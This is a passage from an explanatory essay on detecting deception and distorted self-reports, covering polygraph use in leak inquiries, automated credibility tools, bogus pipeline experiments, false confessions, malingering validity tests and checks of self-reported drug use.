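Agencies have recently used polygraphs more to look for people who talk to reporters. The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it had begun testing employees for this purpose (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's senior military planning staff. The group included officers and civilians, and examiners asked them whether they had given unauthorized information to journalists, according to a New York Times report cited in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026). The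 leaks included information about a munitions shortage caused by the Iran war. Officials told CBS News that some of the military's highest-ranking officials took the tests (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026).

An inquiry like this falls between screening and the investigation of a single incident. Investigators know that particular leaks happened, but asking whether someone gave information to any journalist is still fairly broad. The base rate is probably much higher than in routine screening, especially if investigators chose people who had access to the leaked material. The Joint Staff has roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026), so the 50 were about 3 percent of it.

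A higher base rate helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose 5 of the 50 had leaked and the polygraph performed as it does at the Council's first threshold, where 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of honest people fail. On average, 4 leakers and about 7 innocent people would fail, so a person who failed would have roughly a 36 percent chance of being a leaker. With only one leaker among the 50, the chance would be about 9 percent.

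In late October, the Pentagon fired Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director for strategy, plans and policy, who was accused of leaking classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). An unnamed Pentagon official said Sylvia had failed three polygraphs, according to *'So odd': Questions fly as Hegseth team changes major 'misconduct' story* (Raw Story, 2026). The Pentagon's public statement mentioned an Air Force investigation but did not name him. *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) cites a US official who said Sylvia had failed four polygraphs and then acknowledged misconduct.

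Failing a polygraph three or four times is weaker evidence of lying than it would be if each test were independent of the others. An innocent person who reacts strongly to an accusation the first time may well do so again, and will have more reason to be afraid after failing once. Repeating the test can correct for chance fluctuations in someone's readings, but not for a lasting tendency to react.

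If the general did admit to leaking, his admission is much better evidence than the failed tests, and the investigators may have used the polygraph much as the Council recommended. If officials dismissed him because of the tests alone, they did what the Council warned against. The statements from unnamed officials don't establish which happened. Attorneys cited in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) said that telling the press about the results may have been unlawful.

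### Automated credibility assessment

As of July 2026, the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to estimate people's trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that such methods lacked scientific support and would compound the polygraph's errors. At the end of September, DCSA replied that its current research on modernizing the polygraph used no generative AI or large language models and did not analyze voices or facial expressions. It said it would keep monitoring the technologies it had ruled out. It did not address the other models in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find patterns of deceptive speech.

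DCSA has gone further with eye tracking. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* follows the project through budget documents. The agency began with EyeDetect, a commercial system that uses infrared cameras to measure pupils and eye movements while people answer questions on a screen, then calculates a credibility score. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing EyeDetect on personnel in specialized training, with mixed results. DCSA still commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a scoring algorithm that the government would own, and Congress added $3 million for the work in fiscal 2023. University researchers later ran field trials.

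The budget documents for fiscal 2026 still included plans to collect EyeDetect data but listed no new funding. As of 2025, no directive authorized adjudicators to use eye-movement scores as evidence in clearance decisions. DCSA says it will give its findings to decision makers, who could still authorize that use.

In 2003, the National Research Council expected only a modest gain from computerized scoring of polygraph charts. Better software might improve on human examiners because it can use more of the recorded data and weigh it more consistently, but no scoring method can tell a frightened honest person from a liar if both produce the same readings.

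Developers would also need many real screening tests for which they knew who had lied. At the time of the review, federal agencies did not collect screening data in a form that allowed anyone to measure accuracy. Developers could train a model on the examiners' verdicts instead, but it would learn to reproduce the examiners' mistakes too.

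## Getting admissions from people who believe lies will be detected

Even an inaccurate polygraph may draw out admissions, because people who expect their lies to be detected have less reason to lie. Psychologists have studied this effect with a procedure called the bogus pipeline. They use a fake device to convince people that false answers will be detected, then compare their answers with those other people give under ordinary questioning.

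### How the bogus pipeline works

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, proposed the method as a way to measure attitudes that people might be embarrassed to admit. They assumed that nobody wants a machine to second-guess them. A person who thinks the machine already knows the answer gains nothing by lying, and risks looking dishonest as well. Sigall and a colleague, Page, used a version that went roughly like this:

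1. The participant fills in a short questionnaire about harmless matters, such as taste in films and music. An accomplice secretly copies the answers.
2. The experimenter seats the participant at a console with a steering wheel and a scale from −3 to 3, and attaches electrodes to the participant's forearms. The machine, the experimenter explains, picks up the first tiny muscle movements toward an answer, before the participant can distort it.
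3. The experimenter reads out the harmless questions while the accomplice, hidden in the next room, moves the needle on the machine's meter to match the copied answers. On one question, the experimenter invites the participant to try to fool the machine.
4. The experimenter compares the readings with the questionnaire, and they match every time.
5. The experimenter covers the meter and asks the questions that the study is really about. The participant has to predict what the machine will show.

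A comparison group answers the same questions by turning the wheel, but the machine is switched off and they are asked to be honest. Real polygraph examiners often begin with a similar demonstration. The examinee picks a number, lies about it, and then sees that the chart revealed the lie.

In one experiment, 60 white male students judged how well various traits described either "Americans" or Black people. The average rating of Black people for "honest" was 0.67 under ordinary questioning and −0.33 with the machine. For "lazy," it was −0.73 under ordinary questioning and 0.60 with the machine. Students also rated "Americans" more favorably with the machine, giving them 0.60 for "honest" instead of −0.27. In another experiment, women met a man who had just been rude to a stranger on the phone. Those attached to the machine said they disliked him, while those in the comparison group said they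 liked him.

Jones and Sigall warned against assuming that the machine brought out the truth. Nobody had an independent record of what the students really thought, so their answers could not be checked. A student who had heard that most white people harbor hidden prejudice might have predicted a prejudiced reading without knowing whether it was true of him. He might also have thought it safer to overstate his prejudice than to claim tolerance and risk a reading that showed otherwise. The experiments also did not show whether a firm request for complete candor would have worked as well.

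*20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that, on average, people gave less socially desirable answers when they believed a machine could detect lies. The effect was statistically significant, and it was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output. Guessing may make people more honest, but the difference could equally arise because guessing what a machine will show is a different task from describing one's own opinion.

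### Telling smokers about a test

Smoking is a better subject for this research because it leaves chemical traces. Researchers have told people, mostly adolescents, that a breath or saliva sample would show whether they smoked, and then asked them if they did. Only some of the researchers analyzed the samples.

*Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking* (Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, 1993) pooled 30 comparisons from 15 papers. The weighted average difference between the groups was only 0.05 standard deviations (*d*), with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.09. If 20 percent of a group would ordinarily admit to smoking, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 22 percent.

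How researchers presented the test seemed to matter a great deal:

| Presentation of the test | Comparisons | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | 1 | 1.16 |
| Live demonstration and video | 1 | 0.92 |
| Video | 5 | 0.22 |
| Spoken explanation | 19 | 0.01 |
| Cartoon | 4 | −0.03 |

Both live demonstrations come from a single study, and only 36 people saw them, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the pattern makes sense, because anyone can claim to have an infallible test, and a teenager has little reason to believe the claim without seeing the test work.

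The effect was also larger (0.31 against 0.02) in the six comparisons that used samples to exclude nonsmokers. This may be partly because nonsmokers have nothing to admit. If 10 percent of a school class smokes and a warning raises the share of smokers who admit it from 50 to 70 percent, the share of the whole class admitting to smoking rises only from 5 to 7 percent. A small study could easily miss that difference, so some of the apparent failures may be real effects in groups with too few smokers to show them.

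Later results are mixed. According to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review of drug surveys, the bogus pipeline has generally failed to increase adolescents' reports of substance use. It also describes a study of pregnant women in which those who expected their answers to be checked were nearly twice as likely to report drinking. Pregnant women who drink may feel more pressure to hide it than teenagers do, so the threat of a test could change more of their answers.

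Even warning people about a real test does not guarantee honesty. In *Refinement of cg05575921 demethylation response in nascent smoking*, a study of how smoking alters adolescents' DNA, researchers told participants that they would test for tobacco. Among those who tested positive, 67 percent in one round and 55 percent in another still denied recent nicotine use. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have reduced denials a little.

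*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments published from 2017 to 2021 and found three papers on the bogus pipeline, two of which reported significantly less socially desirable answering. One of the two improved on the original design by attaching sensors to everyone. The researchers told one group that the sensors measured muscle activity and the other that they detected lies, so discomfort from wearing them could not explain the difference.

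Researchers can often get franker answers by offering privacy. In *A reexamination of the bogus pipeline*, Hill, Dill and Davenport found across three experiments that anonymity improved reports of sensitive behavior more than the bogus pipeline did. The British soldiers in Iraq likewise reported more PTSD symptoms on an anonymous form. Anonymity can help researchers estimate how many people in a group smoke, but it doesn't help an agency that has to decide about a particular applicant.

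### Admissions in polygraph sessions

Polygraph examiners tell many stories of people confessing before, during or after a test. In a polygraph session, for example, the man described earlier admitted to using marijuana, but he left it off a later security form. It is hard to say what made the difference, since a session also involves a long conversation with a persistent examiner.

According to the National Research Council, people will probably make admissions under any technique, accurate or not, if they believe it will catch liars and fear the consequences of being caught. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one, but that doesn't prove the two are equally effective. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a real polygraph, an inert one or an ordinary interview of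 the same length, and counting only the admissions that investigators could confirm.

Counts of admissions can also make a program look better than it is, because they may include acts that are not central to the investigation. In 2012, reporters for the newspaper group McClatchy found that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had rewarded examiners for extracting personal confessions, sometimes with cash bonuses. That incentive gives examiners good reason to question applicants about their private lives beyond what matters for security.

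The earlier calculation about hiding a fault on a security form suggests that minor admissions will be the most common kind. If the extra penalty for lying is again as bad as losing the clearance, someone who thinks the polygraph has a 30 percent chance of catching a lie is better off confessing to a fault that has less than a 60 percent chance of leading to denial, and hiding anything worse. A spy could face decades in prison after confessing, and so would need to be almost certain of being caught before confession made sense. A program could therefore collect hundreds of confessions to old drug use and none to spying.

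### Testing sex offenders in England and Wales

Britain has some of the better evidence comparing what offenders disclose with and without polygraph testing. The Offender Management Act 2007 lets the authorities require polygraph tests of sex offenders released from prison on licence, meaning under supervision and subject to conditions. Prosecutors cannot use what offenders say in the session, or their bodily reactions, as evidence against them in criminal proceedings. Probation services in the East and West Midlands piloted the tests from April 2009 to October 2011.

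Gannon, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot with sexual offenders*, compared these offenders with others who did not take the tests. They counted "clinically significant disclosures," meaning new information from an offender that led to a change in supervision, management, risk assessment or treatment. In the polygraph group, 76.5 percent made at least one, compared with 51.2 percent of the others. If the groups were otherwise alike, testing led about 25 more offenders in every 100 to disclose something that officials acted on.

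That is a substantial difference, and the definition excludes the most trivial admissions. But testing also gave offenders another long interview about their behavior, and some might have disclosed as much to a patient interviewer without a polygraph. Probation officers may also have taken a remark more seriously because it came from a polygraph session, which would have made it more likely to count as significant. A disclosure that led to a change in supervision may still have been false, and more disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer new crimes.

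The government extended polygraph testing of high-risk sex offenders across the Probation Service in 2014. In July 2021 it began a three-year pilot with high-risk domestic abusers in four probation regions, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet*. The pilot uses a randomized controlled trial, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*. Random assignment makes it much less likely that differences between the offenders explain the result, but the trial can separate the effect of the machine from that of the interview only if the comparison group is interviewed too. The Ministry of Justice (2025) has since proposed extending polygraph testing to some people convicted of murder.

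### When people learn that the test is weak

An agency that relies on people believing in a weak test has to worry that they will read the research. If the applicant who expected a 30 percent chance of detection now thinks it is 10 percent, only faults that carry less than a 20 percent chance of denial are worth confessing. People with something serious to hide are the most likely to read it. A foreign intelligence service can also explain the polygraph's weaknesses to its agents, so admissions may come increasingly from people who pose little danger.

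The National Research Council thought that evidence of inaccuracy would surely undermine the polygraph's utility in the long run. That may be true, but in the British pilot, which began six years after the Council published its criticisms, offenders in the polygraph group still disclosed more than those outside it. Belief in these machines can be stubborn. Some participants in bogus pipeline experiments kept insisting that the device worked after the researchers told them it was a fake.

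Agencies benefit if examinees overestimate the polygraph, but they also need security officials to know how often it fails. Many of those officials have to take the test themselves, so an agency cannot easily teach the two groups different things about it. An accurate test avoids this problem, because publishing the evidence for it should make people more inclined to tell the truth.

The deception is also an ethical problem. In *Ethical Issues in the Use of the Bogus Pipeline*, Aguinis and Handelsman present a debate between a critic and a defender of the method, drawing on arguments about consequences and duties. A psychologist can at least explain the trick after the study, when little has happened to the participant. A government that used an inert machine on job applicants would be lying to people whose livelihoods depended on the result, and would have to keep lying for the method to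 keep working. An examiner who tells someone that a real polygraph is almost never wrong does something similar.

### False confessions

Laboratory experiments show that innocent people also confess, although in theory a threat of detection should affect only people with something to hide. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had 75 students type on a computer after warning them that pressing the ALT key would crash it. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key. None had, but 69 percent signed a confession, 28 percent came to believe they had done it, and 9 percent invented details to explain how. Every student signed if they had been typing fast and a supposed witness said she saw them press the key.

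Pressing the wrong key is an easy mistake and the students had little to lose, so we can infer almost nothing from these rates about how often innocent people would confess to espionage. The rates are more relevant to screening questions about careless handling of documents, where people may be unsure what they have done. If an examiner tells such a person that the polygraph shows a reaction, the false result could lead them to confess to something they didn't do, much as the false witness did with the students.

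In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) arranged for some students to deliberately break the rules by helping another person with a problem. The experimenter then accused both these students and innocent ones of cheating. Without special pressure, 46 percent of the guilty and 6 percent of the innocent confessed. When the experimenter played down the offense and offered a deal, the figures rose to 87 and 43 percent.

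The pressure nearly doubled the number of true confessions but made each confession much weaker evidence. If half of those accused are guilty, the chance that a person who confesses is guilty falls from 88 to 67 percent. If only one in ten is guilty, as might happen when investigators question everyone in an office, that chance falls from 46 to 18 percent. An agency that only counted confessions would see the large increase but not the drop in their reliability.

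These tactics did not involve a machine. *Inside Interrogation* (Perillo and Kassin, 2011) tested a tactic closer to the bogus pipeline, a bluff in which the experimenter claims to have evidence that will soon reveal what happened. The bluff also led innocent people to confess. Some apparently thought they could safely sign to end the unpleasantness because the evidence would clear them later. An inert machine will never produce that evidence, so investigators need to confirm an admission from another source before acting on it.

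## Testing for exaggerated or concealed symptoms

Investigators can sometimes confirm an admission by finding the stolen object or the missing document. Psychologists usually have much less evidence to check a person's complaints of headaches, memory loss or hearing voices. Disability pensions, injury payments and insanity defenses can depend on such complaints, so psychologists have developed ways to test whether they are credible.

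The main worry is malingering, which means inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for an outside reward, such as money, drugs or escape from prosecution. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) cites an estimate that malingering by adult disability claimants cost the US social security system $20 billion in 2011. Any such figure depends on the share of claimants who malinger, which is hard to measure. Believing a false complaint can also harm patients by giving them treatment they don't need, and rejecting a true one can leave a sick person without an income.

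Clinicians, like interviewers, can't rely on their impressions. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which clinicians judged the credibility of complaints poorly, sometimes no better than chance. It gives the agreed view of 20 specialists in neuropsychology, which uses tests of memory, attention and other abilities to study how well the brain is working.

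### Symptom tests and performance tests

A symptom validity test checks whether a person's complaints are credible. It may be a separate questionnaire or a validity scale inside a longer one. A performance validity test checks whether a person's score on a test of ability reflects what they can really do. It is typically a task that looks difficult but is easy enough for most people with genuine brain injuries to do well.

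Psychologists used to call performance tests "effort tests" because they seemed to show whether a person was trying. Sweet and colleagues reject the name because deliberately giving wrong answers can also take effort.

A person can fail a performance test and pass a symptom test, or the reverse. For example, an accident victim might fake memory loss while playing down a history of depression. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, a study of adults seeking an assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), found that performance tests gave information that symptom tests did not.

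### Scoring worse than a guesser

The Test of Memory Malingering is a common performance test. The examiner shows the person 50 simple drawings, then 50 pairs, each with one of those drawings and a new one. The person picks the drawing they saw before. The examiner then repeats the procedure. Recognizing a picture is much easier than recalling it, so even patients with real memory problems usually do well. Fewer than 45 correct answers on the second round counts as a failure.

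Someone with no memory of the drawings would have to guess, and would get about 25 right. The chance of getting 18 or fewer is

[C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,18)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.032

where C(50,*k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* answers right. A guesser therefore scores this badly about 3 percent of the time. The chance of 15 or fewer is about 1 in 300, and of 12 or fewer about 1 in 6,500. A person who scores 12 has almost certainly recognized many of the drawings and chosen the other one, which takes the very memory they claim to have lost.

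The 3 percent is the chance that a guesser will score 18 or less, which is different from the chance that a person with such a score was guessing. The chance of at least one such score rises with repeated testing, to about 9 percent for a guesser who takes three such tests.

Sweet and colleagues accept a score significantly below chance as evidence of deliberate failure, and of malingering if the person stands to gain. But a cautious faker can avoid scoring that low by getting 35 answers right. A score of 35 still fails the test, but only because genuine patients rarely do so badly, so the evidence of faking depends on which patients the researchers used for comparison.

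### Symptoms that patients rarely report

Questionnaires can detect exaggeration because people who fake an illness often don't know which symptoms go together or how common they are. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), whose current adult version, the MMPI-3, has 335 true-or-false items. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Scales* lists its validity scales, including five for exaggeration. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* describes what the corresponding scales measured in the previous version, the MMPI-2-RF:

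| MMPI-3 scale | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Infrequent Responses (F) | Many answers that are unusual in the general population |
| Infrequent Psychopathology Responses (Fp) | Many answers that are unusual even among psychiatric patients |
| Infrequent Somatic Responses (Fs) | Many physical complaints that are unusual among medical patients |
| Symptom Validity Scale (FBS) | Physical and cognitive complaints associated with heavy exaggeration |
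| Response Bias Scale (RBS) | Exaggerated memory complaints |

A person with schizophrenia may score high on F because they really have experiences that most people never have. Fp reduces this problem by using psychiatric patients as the comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scale has 20 items and that 5 percent of genuine patients endorse each one. If their answers were independent, only about 1 patient in 390 would endorse five or more. In practice, a very ill patient may have several rare symptoms at once, so false alarms would be more common than that. The method requires norms for how often genuine patients give each answer, and nobody has comparable norms for AI models.

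Someone who answered at random would endorse about 10 of the 20 items without meaning to exaggerate. The MMPI-3 therefore has separate scales for inconsistent answers and for a habit of answering "true" or "false" regardless of the item. Psychologists check these before interpreting the exaggeration scales.

### Faults that almost everyone has

Other people want to look healthier than they are. Picard, Aparcero and colleagues cite fitness-for-duty evaluations, pre-sentencing assessments and hearings on whether to commit someone to a hospital as examples. Job applicants do much the same on hiring questionnaires.

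The MMPI-3 has two scales for detecting people who present themselves too favorably. A high score on Uncommon Virtues (L) means a person has denied faults most people would admit to. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* gives an example from the 15-item L scale of an older version, the MMPI-2: "I do not always tell the truth." Anyone who answers "false" is claiming never to lie. Adjustment Validity (K) is subtler and detects claims to be unusually calm and well adjusted. One of the MMPI-2's K items is about being badly hurt by criticism.

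These scales can show that a person's denials deserve little weight, but not whether the person is hiding anything, or what, since a few people really are unusually scrupulous or content. The evidence is thinner for the newer versions. Of the 27 studies that Picard and colleagues combined, 22 used the MMPI-2 and five used the MMPI-2-RF.

### How researchers validate the tests

In a simulation study, researchers ask volunteers to fake an illness and compare their scores with those of honest participants. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* used this design with the Test of Memory Malingering, which flagged 16 of the 20 volunteers told to fake and none of the honest participants. The researchers know who is faking, but volunteers have less to gain and less time to prepare than real claimants.

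The choice of honest participants also matters. *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) found that the MMPI-3's scales detected both exaggeration and concealment, but the study included no patients. Sweet and colleagues question the value of comparisons without patients once a test is past early development, because clinicians need to tell fakers from people who are ill.

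The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is a 75-item questionnaire about unlikely symptoms. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* reports that it caught 95.6 percent of the fakers in research on college students told to fake or answer honestly. But *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the test's specificity, the share of honest respondents who pass, at only 37 to 59 percent among clinical patients. That estimate may be too low, because the underlying studies assumed that every patient was honest and so counted every failure as a false alarm.

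A known-groups study uses real claimants, whom researchers classify as credible or not by other evidence. This is more realistic, but the other evidence usually includes older validity tests. If those tests wrongly flag people with little schooling, a new test that makes the same mistake will look accurate. Researchers may also exclude genuine patients who fail the older tests, which makes the new test's specificity look better than it is.

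One of the better ways to evaluate a new test is to compare people who are suing over a mild head injury and fail several existing tests with people who have moderate or severe brain injuries and no lawsuit. The litigants should have recovered, so if they do worse on the new test than the more seriously injured patients, brain damage is an unlikely explanation.

Sweet and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of performance tests. In the first, from 2001, the tests detected an average of 56 percent of fakers and correctly cleared 95 percent of honest patients. In the second, from 2011, the figures were 69 and 90 percent. Developers accept missing many fakers to avoid accusing honest patients, so passing one test is only modest evidence that a patient is honest.

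The MMPI's exaggeration scales also work, but they may separate honest people from malingerers less sharply than expected. *The detection of content-based invalid responding* (2016), a meta-analysis of the MMPI-2-RF, found that the two groups' scores were much closer together than the traditional cutoffs would suggest.

### What a failed test means

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The table shows its results for 100 people in a setting where distortion is common, perhaps injury lawsuits, and for 100 people in a setting where it is rarer.

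| | 40 of 100 distort | 10 of 100 distort |
|---|---|---|
| Distorters who fail | 24 | 6 |
| Honest people who fail | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of distortion after a failure | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of distortion after a pass | 23% | 5% |

Failing the test is strong evidence of dishonesty in the first setting, but most people who fail it in the second are honest.

A clinician needs to know the base rate to use this arithmetic, but it is hard to establish. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies in which 6,484 patients took performance tests during ordinary clinical care. Overall, 16 percent failed, compared with 10 percent in the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain.

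Roor and colleagues apply these figures to two imaginary epilepsy patients who fail a test with 69 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The chance that the patient's performance was invalid is 43 percent for the one who wants to return to work and 57 percent for the one who has applied for disability benefits.

This calculation treats the share of patients who fail as if it were the share who distort. With 90 percent specificity, 10 percent of an honest group would fail, so every failure among patients with nothing to gain could be a false alarm. An overall failure rate of 16 percent would then mean that only about 10 percent distort, and the probability that the second patient is distorting would fall from 57 percent to 44. If specificity were 95 percent, about 17 percent would be distorting and the second patient's probability would be 74 percent, so a five-point error in specificity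 can change the result by 30 points. Specificity may well be that high for some patients, since only 6 percent of those with Parkinson's disease failed.

### How common distortion is

Estimates of the failure rate vary with the patients, the setting and the test. In Roor and colleagues' data, 17 percent of people assessed for ADHD failed, as did 33 percent of those with psychogenic seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have psychological causes. Failure rates differed about as much between tests, with 25 percent of patients failing the Word Memory Test and 9 percent failing the Test of Memory Malingering.

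The high rate for psychogenic seizures may be due more to the setting than to the condition. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, a research study of similar patients, found average failure rates of 2 to 8 percent across patients and comparison groups, with no significant difference between them. People who volunteer for research may be less impaired and have less to gain from a poor result than those referred to a clinic.

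Symptom questionnaires flag more people. Puente-López and colleagues combined results from 8,844 clinical patients and estimated that 36 percent scored above the SIMS cutoff of 16. Some of these patients were probably exaggerating, but the questionnaire also includes items about low mood and other problems that many patients really have.

The highest figure comes from people seeking disability pensions. *Criteria-Based Validity Assessment in Legal Cases of Claimed Reduced Work Capacity* (Klett, Dohrenbusch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed expert reports on 466 German claimants. The researchers looked for six kinds of discrepancy, such as severe complaints from someone who was coping well with everyday life, or a blood sample with no trace of a medication the person said they were taking. They rated a case implausible if it had at least four, and 54 percent did. That figure depends on the cutoff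 and on the statistical estimates used to fill in missing data, which was a problem in 71 percent of cases.

The claimants' average scores in this study were failing on both validity tests. They averaged 22 on the SIMS, where 17 or more is a failure, and 79 on a word-recognition test, where less than 86 is a failure. Klett and colleagues concluded that scores above 70 on the recognition test did not necessarily indicate faking, and that test cutoffs alone could not settle a legal case. The discrepancy method agreed only moderately with the SIMS. It flagged 64 percent of those who failed the SIMS and cleared 68 percent of those who passed.

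None of these percentages is a rate of malingering, because a person can fail for other reasons.

### Combining several tests

Sweet and colleagues recommend giving several validity tests throughout an examination, covering different abilities and complaints. They generally treat two or more failures as evidence of invalid results. One failure is weak evidence unless the score is significantly below chance. In one study they cite, about 40 percent of credible clinic patients failed a single test, even though they had no motive to fake.

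Failing a second test can greatly raise the probability that a person is distorting. If 10 percent of people distort and each test has 60 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the probability is 40 percent after one failure and 80 percent after two, provided the tests' errors are independent. They may not be, since a patient who failed the first test because of poor English may fail the second for the same reason. If half of the honest people who failed one test also failed the other, the probability after two failures would be only about 44 percent.

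Giving more tests also makes it more likely that an honest patient will fail some of them. If honest patients had an independent 10 percent chance of failing each of seven tests, 15 percent of them would fail at least two. Sweet and colleagues report that simulations have overestimated how often this happens in real patients, probably because most credible patients pass by a wide margin. They consider the two-failure rule reasonable for up to about seven to nine tests, but found too little evidence to agree on a rule for larger numbers.

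### Illness, culture and coaching

Some people fail these tests because they are too ill to pass. *To adjust or not to adjust*, a study of older Portuguese adults with dementia, found that the cutoff on the second round of the Test of Memory Malingering had to drop to 32 for 94 percent of them to pass. On a test that uses strings of digits, a cutoff of 6 or below wrongly flagged 59 percent. In one study in Roor and colleagues' review, 72 percent of patients with severe schizophrenia failed.

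Evaluators can reduce false positives by lowering cutoffs or by requiring failures on two tests that tend to misclassify different people. Sweet and colleagues cite a study of early Alzheimer's disease in which 13 percent of patients failed a digit test and 70 percent failed a word-recognition test, but only 5 percent failed both. They also argue that research does not support blaming several failures on depression, anxiety, pain or fatigue. Genuine impairment is therefore a much less persuasive explanation for a claimant with a mild head injury than for someone who needs round-the-clock care.

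Culture and language are harder to allow for. Sweet and colleagues advise clinicians to adjust their thresholds, but acknowledge that researchers have validated fewer tests for ethnic minorities. More than half of the studies that Roor and colleagues reviewed did not report the patients' language or how well they spoke it. Without that information, a clinician can't adjust precisely and may have to give a failed test less weight.

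A lawyer or a website can also tell claimants what to expect. Eight of the 20 instructed fakers who took the Test of Memory Malingering later identified it as a test for faking. At least four of those eight still failed, since only four of the 20 passed, but a claimant with months to prepare might do better. Psychologists try to keep test materials secret. Sweet and colleagues also recommend developing tests that measure response times or look for patterns across many scores, because these are harder to fake.

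### From a failed test to an accusation

To call someone a malingerer, a clinician has to establish that the symptoms are false or grossly exaggerated, that the person is misreporting them on purpose, and that the motive is an outside reward. A failed test is usually evidence only of false or exaggerated symptoms. People with factitious disorder knowingly feign illness, apparently for attention or care, while others believe they are ill and overstate their symptoms without meaning to deceive. *Causal attribution in forensic psychological injury* adds misunderstanding, pain and fatigue to the possible explanations, and stresses that neither kind of validity test is a lie detector.

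Some psychologists therefore prefer other words to "malingering". *The place of validity tests in psychiatric diagnosis* (2025) recommends "over-reporting" and "underperformance" in clinical practice, because they are easier to substantiate and carry less moral judgment. Sweet and colleagues still consider "malingering" appropriate when the incentive, several test results, the medical records and the person's behavior outside the clinic all support it. They leave any finding of fraud to the courts. A confirmed malingerer may also have a real illness, so a finding of malingering does not establish how disabled the person is.

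Leonhard and Leonhard (2024) go further and argue that the tests are too scientifically dubious for expert testimony. *The (Small) World of Validity Test Research According to Leonhard and Leonhard* disputes the rigor of their critique. The tests have wide support among the people who use them. In a 2020 survey that Sweet and colleagues cite, only one of 1,699 respondents strongly disagreed that there was enough research to justify performance tests. But this support is limited evidence that the tests are accurate, since clinicians rarely find out whether a particular patient was faking.

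## Checking self-reported drug use and offending against tests and records

Drug use is easier to verify than a headache or memory loss because many drugs leave traces in urine and hair. Some crimes are also recorded in police and court files. Researchers have compared people's answers with both kinds of evidence and found mistakes in the answers, the tests and the files.

### How researchers run the comparison

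The researchers ask people whether they have used a drug in a given period, collect urine, saliva or hair that covers roughly the same period, and count how often the two agree. Steinhoff, Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *When Substance Use Is Underreported*, did this with about 1,000 young adults in Zurich. The participants, who were about 20 years old, answered on a computer in a university laboratory. Most then gave three centimeters of hair from near the scalp, which holds traces from about the previous three months. The results for cocaine were as follows:

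| | Cocaine in hair | No cocaine in hair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Reported no use | 46 | 889 | 935 |
| Total | 94 | 907 | 1,001 |

Of the 94 people whose hair tested positive for cocaine, 48 admitted using it, a sensitivity of 51 percent. Of the 907 who tested negative, 889 denied using it, a specificity of 98 percent. The hair test was positive for 73 percent of the people who admitted use (48/66) and 5 percent of those who denied it (46/935).

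Answers about cocaine use matched hair test results for 94 percent of the 1,001 participants. But 91 percent tested negative, so 91 percent of answers would have matched even if everyone had denied using cocaine. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers and tests agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa in this study was 0.57.

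Comparing totals can also understate denial. Only 66 participants reported using cocaine, 30 percent fewer than the 94 whose hair tested positive, yet 49 percent of those 94 had denied using it. The difference between the totals is smaller because the tests did not confirm 18 of the 66 admissions, and these offset some of the denials.

The 46 people who denied recent cocaine use may not have been lying. At least 19 percent of them said they had used it in the past year, so they may have misjudged the date, or their hair may have held older traces. Chemical evidence suggested that fewer than one in ten had only touched the drug or been near it. Among people who admitted use, those whose hair test did not confirm it were more likely to have used the drug only once, perhaps too little for the test to detect.

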